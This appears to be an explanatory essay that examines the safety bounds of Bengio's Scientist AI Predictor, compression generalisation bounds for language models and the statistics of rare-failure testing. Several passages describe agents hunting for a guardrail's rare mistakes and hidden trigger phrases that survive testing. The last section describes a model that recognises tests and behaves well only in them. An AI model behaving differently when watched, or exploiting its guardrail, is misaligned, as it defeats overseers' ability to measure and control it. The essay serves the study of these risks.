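Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) describes an early version of the cautious guardrail, in which a neural network estimates how plausible each hypothesis is. The aim is a bound on risk that becomes exact as computing power grows and learning methods improve. Bengio calls it "a nice theoretical reassurance" that more computation could in principle drive the network's training errors to zero. The essay gives no rate, so a developer with a fixed budget can't use it to determine how large the remaining errors are.

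It identifies the serious danger as a "missing mode", a plausible hypothesis to which the network gives almost no probability. Giving an implausible hypothesis too much probability only makes the AI too cautious. If the exact posterior gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that a drug is lethal, but the network gives it one in a billion, then a million hypotheses sampled from the network have only a 0.1% chance of including it. A check based on those samples will probably miss the error.

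Bengio therefore proposes to sample from a second, more exploratory model as well. He also wants the AI to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans have missed.

### What the Predictor estimates

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, develops this idea into a system called the Scientist AI Predictor. Given a statement and some context, it outputs the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate established facts, such as proven theorems, from claims that somebody made. If a website claims that the Earth accelerates upwards, the data record only that the website made this claim. The Predictor has to explain why the website made it, and one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true.

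The data set is fixed, and training targets the posterior given those data, written Pₙ. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answers match Pₙ exactly. Developers are not allowed to reward the Predictor for any effect its answers have on the world.

A guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the Predictor, the same network that produced the answer, to estimate the log-odds of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and it withholds the answer if release raises the estimate by at least a threshold α. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.)

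A Predictor counts as dangerous if its whole guarded deployment would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. This increase, calculated with the posterior Pₙ, is the Predictor's residual risk.

### Safety in the limit

The paper's Appendix A offers a simple result as a fallback. If Q_t is the Predictor after t training steps and a(Q) is the residual risk of a Predictor Q, then

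lim a(Q_t) = a(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe as t → ∞.

The equality relies on the Predictor converging to the posterior. The inequality is a separate assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. Limiting the risk of each answer does not guarantee this. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases add up, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, which turns a probability of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say developers must check or assume the inequality.

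The paper also assumes convergence. Under Assumption 4.13, the share of deployment questions on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior tends to zero as training continues. An objective with a single minimum does not by itself ensure this, because training may not reach the minimum.

Proposition 4.14 shows that, under the assumption, confident mistakes become rare. An example of a confident mistake is a harm estimate below 5% when the posterior gives more than 10%. Any such mistake involves a gap of more than five percentage points. By assumption, the share of questions with a gap that large tends to zero, so the share of confident mistakes does too. A sufficient training time therefore exists, but neither the proposition nor the assumption specifies how long it is.

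Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe their accuracy claims as asymptotic and exclude corrections for finite data and computation. They add that at any finite stage the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions, and that its error rate need not fall steadily. If one question in a million leads to a confident mistake, a system that answers a million independently drawn questions has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake.

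Developers could allow for errors with a safety margin. If they knew that the Predictor was never off by more than two percentage points, an estimate below 3% would guarantee a posterior probability below 5%. But to choose the margin, they need to know how large the error can be, and the paper leaves it to future work to measure the error due to limited computation.

The assumption also depends on who chooses the questions. An agent that searches for the guardrail's rare mistakes will find them far more often than random questions would. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because there is always some way past an imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain.

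### A bound for every training step

Even if training ends at a safe Predictor, it could pass through dangerous ones on the way. Theorem 5.26 addresses this by sorting Predictors into loss bands, each of which contains the Predictors with about the same training loss. It then compares trained networks with randomly initialised networks in the same band, using two numbers:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band among randomly initialised networks.
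- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

The theorem states that, at every training step t,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The proof takes a weighted average over the bands. Suppose that at some step 70% of training runs are in a low-loss band and 30% in a higher one. Among random networks, one in a billion is dangerous in the low band and 0.4 in a billion in the high band. If C_bad is 1,000, training can multiply these fractions by up to 1,000, to 1 and 0.4 in a million. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 in a million. The average can't exceed the larger of the two bands' bounds, one in a million, however the runs are spread over the bands.

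If C_bad is a billion, the same calculation gives a bound of 100%, which rules nothing out. The theorem requires only that some finite C_bad exist and that training never produce a Predictor that was impossible at initialisation. With finitely many bands, a finite C_bad always exists. No fraction can exceed 1, so training can't multiply a band's dangerous fraction by more than 1 divided by its initial value. The largest of these limits across all bands works as C_bad, but multiplying it by R_shell gives at least 100%. The theorem is informative only if someone can show that C_bad is much smaller than this.

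### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might require the Predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

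But the number is so small because it assumes independent errors, and a network's errors are rarely independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. For example, a Predictor that has not learned how conversations affect mental health would give the same probability of harm whether or not a reply goes out. The guardrail would detect no difference and release every reply, so all 10,000 errors would have the same cause.

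An untrained network that answers about 50% to everything would also release every reply. So if the unrestrained chatbot is harmful, most untrained guardrails are dangerous. R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous guardrails in any band, would then be close to 1.

A more detailed bound in the paper's Appendix B avoids this problem by treating each band separately and weighting it by the probability that a training run is in it. Untrained networks therefore stop affecting the bound once the run has left their band. The bound then depends on how many dangerous Predictors there are among those with a low loss. The paper requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight, so that ignorance about harm noticeably raises the loss. But if only 0.01% of the training questions are about mental health, complete ignorance of it may add little to the average loss.

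Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous if it happened to favour harm. They expect it to be rare, because it would clash with paraphrases and logical consequences that training also covers.

Appendix B also estimates the rarity geometrically. It treats a Predictor's deviations from the posterior as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per possible question. Suppose there are a billion questions, harm depends on 10,000 of them, and the deviations of Predictors in a band are equally likely to point in any direction. Those 10,000 questions then account for, on average, 0.001% of a Predictor's total squared deviation.

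If harm requires 2% of the deviation to fall there, the dangerous fraction is at most about e^(−66,000,000). If harm requires only twice the average share, that bound rises to about e^(−1,930). The estimate also weakens if errors on those questions hardly affect the loss, because Predictors in the same band could then easily make more of them.

### Does training favour dangerous Predictors?

Even e^(−1,930) is tiny, but training can multiply it by a large factor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect the factor's exponent to be of the same order as the number of coordinated errors, which is 10,000 in the example. Multiplying by e^10,000 makes no practical difference to a fraction of e^(−66,000,000), but it makes a bound that starts from e^(−1,930) vacuous.

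The paper argues that C_bad should be small because training contains no signal about the consequences of the Predictor's answers. It expresses this as a symmetry called consequence-invariance. For example, a number might move up or down by one at each step, with the Predictor's published forecasts influencing the direction. If up and down are otherwise interchangeable, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. It can still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which the paper does not analyse.

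Training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident, even without a direct signal that rewards harm. A Predictor that ignores mental health may be easier to learn than one that understands it, so training might often produce the kind that ignores it.

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of predictors, so dangerous agency is unlikely to emerge by accident. But accurate predictors also occupy a tiny part of that space, and training routinely finds them because the objective favours them. The small volume is therefore reassuring only if C_bad is small, meaning that nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors, even indirectly.

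### Testing the two numbers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. To test the claim that R_shell is small, they propose training many Predictors from independent random starting points and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where trained networks end up. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would count against the claim.

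The test can't confirm the claim, as they acknowledge, because failing to find dangerous Predictors does not show how rare they are. Drawing more random networks wouldn't help much, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's. They suggest using methods from statistical physics to sample the rare networks that do. A refutation would also need care, because a search that looks for dangerous Predictors will make them seem more common than they are.

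Researchers could instead estimate the left-hand side of the theorem by counting dangerous Predictors among finished training runs. If 1,000 independent runs produced none, they could be 95% confident that the procedure produces a dangerous one less than about 0.3% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs with no dangerous Predictors, and researchers would need to be able to tell whether each run's Predictor was dangerous.

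### One in a million training runs

The probability in the theorem is over training runs, which differ in their random starting weights, the order of the data and other noise. A bound of one in a million means that if developers repeated the training a million times, they would get, on average, at most one dangerous Predictor at a given step. Like the 95% in Hoeffding's inequality, the bound describes the training procedure, not the one network the developers obtain.

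The bound also applies to each step separately. If it is one in a million at every step, a run of 100,000 steps could have up to a 10% chance of being dangerous at some point. Similarly, if developers save 100 versions during training and deploy the one that scores best, the bound on that version's chance of being dangerous rises to one in 10,000.

### The guarantee in public

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded before the paper came out, Bengio said the Predictor would have an "exponentially small probability" of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. He called such an outcome "astronomically unlikely" and put the level of safety at "99.999% basically". The theorem would support that figure only if C_bad times R_shell were at most 0.00001, and the paper derives no such value.

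Bengio explained the guarantee by comparison with a randomly initialised network, from which he said not much evil could come. The paper acknowledges that it needs the stronger claim that dangerous Predictors are also rare among random networks that happen to have as low a loss as a trained one. An ordinary random network is harmless because it can't do anything well, but that reason doesn't apply to one that predicts accurately. In the interview, Bengio also mentioned adding noise to training among the properties that make the guarantees possible. The paper says only that noise may help and that its effect on C_bad needs further study.

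He also acknowledged that the probability of safety is not 100%, and that the guarantee covers only what the AI does of its own accord, not misuse by people. The guarantee requires training from scratch, so it does not hold if developers fine-tune an existing model, which is one of LawZero's plans for its early experiments. He said that for a first "scrappy" system, "probably the math doesn't apply", though he thought the system would probably be fine.

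LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and adds that the case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". This is accurate if those conditions include small values of C_bad and R_shell. But a reader could easily think the mathematics proves that the chance is small. The theorem proves only the inequality, and the paper argues informally that the right-hand side is small.

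LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, states the aim of building a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". Even with a tiny C_bad · R_shell, the theorem would show only that few training runs produce a Predictor whose deployment adds too much risk of a specified harm, not that the system meets this aim.

### Criticism and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success and would run into the same kinds of alignment failures as agentic AI. It also argues that the method is inadequate for practical and theoretical reasons. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so fast.

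Bengio responds to the worry about time with a plan that yields something useful at every stage, starting with a guardrail for existing agents. He doesn't expect the Predictor to cost much more to train than current models, since it can use the same network designs and raw data. The paper addresses agency by keeping goals out of the Predictor and putting them in separate code that people can audit. The theorem does not cover agents built this way, and the paper leaves their safety to future work.

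Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also discuss forecasts that make themselves true. If voters trust an AI's election forecast, the forecast might come true whichever candidate it names, letting the AI choose the winner. In their design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if a particular forecast were published, and the audited code chooses among the self-consistent forecasts.

Another objection is that a network may hold beliefs it never expresses in its answers. The paper acknowledges that it only partly solves this problem, but argues that hidden beliefs could cause the harms it considers only by making the Predictor underestimate harm on many questions. The training loss penalises such errors, and under the theorem the resulting Predictor counts as dangerous however the errors arose. This reply therefore also depends on C_bad and R_shell being small.

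## Bounds and tests that apply to one trained language model

The theorem about the Scientist AI Predictor limits the share of training runs that go wrong, but nobody can calculate the two numbers in it. Developers usually want to know about the one network they have trained. They can calculate a bound from how much that network can be compressed, or they can test it on fresh inputs. Both methods give explicit figures for a finite amount of data. But most published compression bounds for language models concern how well a model predicts text, and tests can easily miss a rare failure.

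### Networks of infinite width and depth

Some neural networks are universally consistent, as Stone's nearest-neighbour rule is. Older proofs showed only that a wide enough network could come close to the best classifier, and gave no practical way to find that network. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) proved consistency for networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error.

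Their networks are infinitely wide and deep. As the width grows without limit, training becomes equivalent, under certain conditions, to applying a formula that compares a new item with every training example. When the number of layers also grows without limit, the result depends on the activation function, the simple function each artificial neuron applies to its input. Some activation functions produce a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Others produce one that always gives the most common label in the training set. A third group produces a classifier between these two, which takes a weighted vote in which nearer examples count for more. If the weights fall with distance at the right rate for the dimension of the data, the classifier is universally consistent. For two-dimensional data, one suitable activation function is (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12.

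The popular activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leads to the most common label. If 60% of the training pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, an infinitely deep ReLU network of this kind calls every new picture a cat. Real ReLU networks, which have a limited number of layers, are good at telling cats from dogs. Here the infinite network is plainly a poor guide to the finite one, and there is no reason to trust it more when the theorem is favourable. (*Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) offers a separate consistency theorem for ReLU networks.)

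The order of the limits also matters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues make the network infinite for each number of examples n, and only then let n grow. Every network in their sequence is therefore infinite, so the sequence includes no network that anyone has trained. The slow-rate theorem also implies that their classifier has no rate of convergence that holds for every distribution.

### Counting parameters

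The union bound does apply to finite networks, but it gives useless figures for large ones. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 124 million parameters. At 16 bits each, that is about two billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of two billion possible networks of this design. With ten million independent training documents, the union bound lets the true error rate exceed the training error by

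√(2 × 10⁹ · ln 2 / (2 × 10⁷)) ≈ 8.3,

or 830 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 275 billion documents.

More refined measures of a network's capacity have a similar problem. Large networks can memorise random labels, as the Memorize rule does, and any bound that covers all networks of that size must also cover the ones that memorise.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that considering only the networks that training finds may not be enough for uniform convergence to hold. They constructed examples in which gradient descent finds classifiers that do well on fresh data, but each classifier is nearly always wrong on some other data set that is just as typical as the training set. Uniform convergence requires measured and true error to be close for all these classifiers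 on almost every data set, so it fails although the classifiers generalise. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that many published bounds do not reflect the fact that networks generalise better with more data.

### Charging for the length of the file

A compression bound does not treat all networks of a given design alike. It charges each one for the length of its own compressed file, in four steps:

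1. Before looking at the training data, fix a file format for models in which no valid file is the beginning of another.
2. Give each possible file of L bits a share 2^(−L) of the allowed failure probability δ. In such a format, the shares add up to at most 1.
3. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share. By the union bound, the probability that the inequality fails for any of them is at most δ.
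4. Compress the trained model and read off its file length.

With probability at least 1 − δ, it then holds for every model in the format that

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of independent training examples and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. It doesn't matter how training chose the model, because the inequality holds for all of them at once. With ten million documents, a model has to fit into about 72,000 bits, or nine kilobytes, for its error rate to be within 5 points of its training error.

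PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the compression bound from a single model to a probability distribution over models, such as the trained weights plus random noise. They replace L · ln 2 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this distribution and a prior chosen before seeing the data. If the distribution puts all its probability on one model whose prior probability is 2^(−L), the divergence is L · ln 2, as before.

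### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens always has a loss of 15.62 bits, so an upper bound above that is vacuous.

The compression formula requires the loss to have a maximum, but the loss on a token grows without limit as the model's probability for that token approaches zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all tokens, which gets a small weight. With a weight of 10%, the loss on a token can't exceed about 19 bits.

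Researchers trained GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web documents with about nine billion tokens. To keep the file encoding the trained model short, they drew the starting weights from a random seed and let training change them only through a short list of numbers. The resulting bound was 12.12 bits, the first non-vacuous bound for the pretraining of a language model. The bound for the same network trained in the usual way was 70.76 bits.

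The usual network performed far better, though. Its loss on validation documents was 4.35 bits, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, while the compressed model's loss was 10.53 bits, equivalent to about 1,500. The compressed model also often wrote ungrammatical text.

An ordinary test certifies a single model's loss much better than a compression bound does. If the 4.35 bits had been measured on 10,000 fresh documents, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the usual network's true loss to about 4.7 bits at 95% confidence, including the loss added by mixing some guessing into its predictions. Researchers who work on compression bounds mainly want to explain why such large models generalise at all.

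*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtained tighter bounds by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the paper replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for martingales, which allows for this dependence. With a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens and Meta's LLaMA2 models compressed to two bits per parameter, the bound was 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 bits for the one with 70 billion. The larger model predicts text better, but its compressed file is ten times as long, which makes the bound's penalty for model size about three times as large.

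Moving from documents to tokens also restricts the bound to new next tokens drawn after passages already in the data. It does not cover other passages. Lotfi and colleagues point out that most passages could continue in many ways, so a model can't do well by memorising. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and use a model to suggest changes.

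Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded the same quantity with a sharper inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies. They studied the Pythia models, whose training data are public, at the point where each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. This is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. If C is the file length divided by the number of training tokens, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), then the gap between true and training loss is at most

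C · ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + the loss added by compression,

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures the variation in the loss. For a typical model at three bits per parameter, they put the gap at about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, which gives a bound of 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for guessing.

| Model covered by the bound | What the bound limits | Bound | Guessing |
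|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | Loss on new documents | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits |
| LLaMA2-7B at two bits per parameter | Loss on a new next token after passages in the data | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits |
| LLaMA2-70B at two bits per parameter | As above | 6.39 bits | 14.97 bits |
| Typical model in Finzi and colleagues' example | As above | About 5.5 bits | About 15.6 bits |

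In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues shortened the files further. A student model generates many candidate batches of text, and a teacher model trained on real data picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the file only has to record the teacher's choice, which takes few bits when the two models already make similar predictions.

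The files use about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, that gives a gap of about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 nats for a file that uses four bits per parameter and loses no accuracy. The bound gets tighter as models grow, because the file grows more slowly than the number of parameters. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass. After that, the penalty for file length rose faster than the training loss fell.

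The bound covers the student but not the teacher. Producing the file could take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without writing it.

### What next-token loss leaves out

A bound on next-token loss does not limit how often a model does harm, partly because it covers only the average loss. Suppose one token in a million follows a passage that makes the model's prediction as bad as possible, adding 19 bits to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by 0.000019 bits, while even the tightest of these bounds leaves a gap of a sizeable fraction of a bit.

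The loss also measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, not the text it generates. A model that predicts fraudulent emails accurately has a lower loss, and the same ability lets it write them. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of generated text may be more relevant.

The bound covers the compressed model, not the deployed one. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences and found that compression made them forget random sequences much faster than sequences that followed a rule. A secret phrase that makes a model misbehave resembles a random sequence, so compression could remove the misbehaviour from the compressed model while the deployed model still has it.

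A compression bound can cover a model's behaviour directly if that behaviour can be scored. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, then taught a student model to imitate it. The student could differ from the original Qwen model only by a tiny update. The bound's complexity penalty covers the update alone, which requires that the training problems had no influence on the original model.

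The resulting lower bounds on the student's accuracy were 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems, the penalty for the update was 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to an update file of less than a kilobyte.

That is a good result for accuracy, but harmful outputs often have to be much rarer than ordinary errors. If a model has no failures on its training prompts, a sharper version of the formula limits its failure rate to (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With an update of the same size, showing that a model fails less than 0.01% of the time would take about 51 million scored prompts. If the prompts played no part in training, the file-length term, L · ln 2, disappears, and about 30,000 prompts without a failure are enough.

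### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

Since ln 20 is very close to 3, the limit is about 3/N in general. It requires no assumption about how the model works or how its developers trained it.

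Many evaluations report the observed failure rate r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/N) and N is the number of trials. If there are no failures, r is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of N independent trials is approximately normal once N is large enough.

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from r. A Bayesian interval avoids it by starting from a prior, here one in which all failure rates are equally likely.

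| Method | Upper limit, no failures in 20 trials | Upper limit, no failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Usual large-sample interval | 0% | 0% |
| Exact, upper limit only | 13.9% | 0.100% |
| Exact, two-sided | 16.8% | 0.123% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 16.1% | 0.128% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 16.1% | 0.123% |

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations, with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even with small test sets, while the exact two-sided interval was wider than necessary. On a real benchmark with 20 questions about using tools, the usual interval had zero width for some models and extended below 0% or above 100% for others.

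Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual 95% interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but thousands may be too few for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, there is a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials, and the interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. If the rate is one in 30,000, the interval contains it less than 10% of the time. The interval's guarantee is only pointwise, meaning that its coverage tends to 95% for any fixed failure rate above zero as the number of trials N grows, but for every N there are rates that it nearly always misses.

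All these figures assume independent trials. Running 100 prompts 30 times each gives 3,000 replies, but they mostly provide information about those 100 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a milder case where several questions share a passage of text. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that modelled the grouping had the right coverage at every test size.

### A one-in-a-million trigger

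Suppose that one input in a million contains a trigger that always makes a model do something harmful. The probability that 100,000 random tests include no trigger is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 90%.

A trigger that appears in about one in a million uses will come up about 100 times in 100 million. A clean run of 100,000 tests, read correctly, only puts an upper limit of about 0.003% on the rate of harmful outcomes, which allows for up to 3,000 of them in 100 million uses. Developers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

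*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that *Deployment Simulation*, a method for estimating how often models misbehave in realistic conversations, has the same limitation. Developers also use red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, which can find a trigger that random tests would miss. But finding one failure doesn't show how often the model will fail, and a search that finds none puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

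Tests can yield more information if researchers record how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that a given prompt elicits a particular behaviour, called its elicitation probability. This probability can be too small for the behaviour to appear in a few replies. The method uses the largest of these probabilities in a sample of prompts to forecast how the model will behave on many more prompts.

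Suppose the largest probability is one in a billion among ten prompts, one in ten million among 100 prompts and one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts. If the pattern continues, the largest will be about 0.1% among 10,000 prompts and 10% among 100,000. This forecast extends well beyond the 1,000 prompts in the sample, but it depends on the pattern continuing. A secret phrase may have no near misses, and then the sample contains no sign of it.

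Another approach is to build a system that generates realistic examples of a model's rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, found that no training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until the behaviour appears often enough and then trains a copy on those examples. If the behaviour occurs once in a million replies, the baseline must sample a million replies on average to get each example.

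### Fifty runs of one recipe

Test results apply to the model that was tested, and a new model trained from the same recipe may differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by comparing 50 training runs of small Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled into batches.

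Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions but often chose different answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between runs, was about 0.5, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two models would agree by chance on 25% of questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Testing one run can therefore predict another's average score fairly well but its answer to a particular question poorly.

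Two of the ten runs of the largest model were outliers in accuracy, and their loss had jumped suddenly during training. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such outliers is 3% to 56%, so even ten runs leave the reliability of a recipe very uncertain. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between runs, though van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable.

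These models are tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a study of ten runs of seven-billion-parameter models, but its intermediate models are not public. Developers can avoid relying on how much larger models vary between runs by testing the particular model they intend to release and retesting it after any further training.

### When test results stop applying

The limit of 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials holds for inputs from the same source as the tests. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 1%. Without a limit on how much the inputs change, the test result does not limit the failure rate in use. For example, an attacker who knows a one-in-a-million trigger can include it in every input. The compression bounds have the same weakness, and Zhu and colleagues state that theirs fail if the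 inputs change and there are no scored examples from the new source.

Reusing a test also weakens the result. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a model, test them all on the same 3,000 prompts, and release one that had no failures. The union bound accounts for this selection by dividing the 5% probability that the bound is wrong by 100, which raises the upper limit on the released model's failure rate from 0.1% to ln(2,000)/3,000, or about 0.25%. If the developers also train the model on the prompts it failed and rerun the test, a perfect score may only mean that it has memorised the answers.

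*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies compression to this problem. An AI agent doing machine-learning research can test ideas on the same validation set any number of times, but must then pass on what it learned in a short message. A second system builds a model from that message without seeing the validation set. Because the number of possible short messages is limited, the union bound can cover all of them, however the agent chose its message. With 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 46,000 validation examples are enough to measure the model's error rate to within 5 percentage points. The bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense.

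Even with new prompts from the right source, a limit on a model's failure rate in tests may not hold in real use if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but behaves in the other 1% as it would in real use. An upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate in tests then allows a failure rate of up to 10% in real use. If it recognises every test, a million clean trials put no limit on its failure rate in real use.
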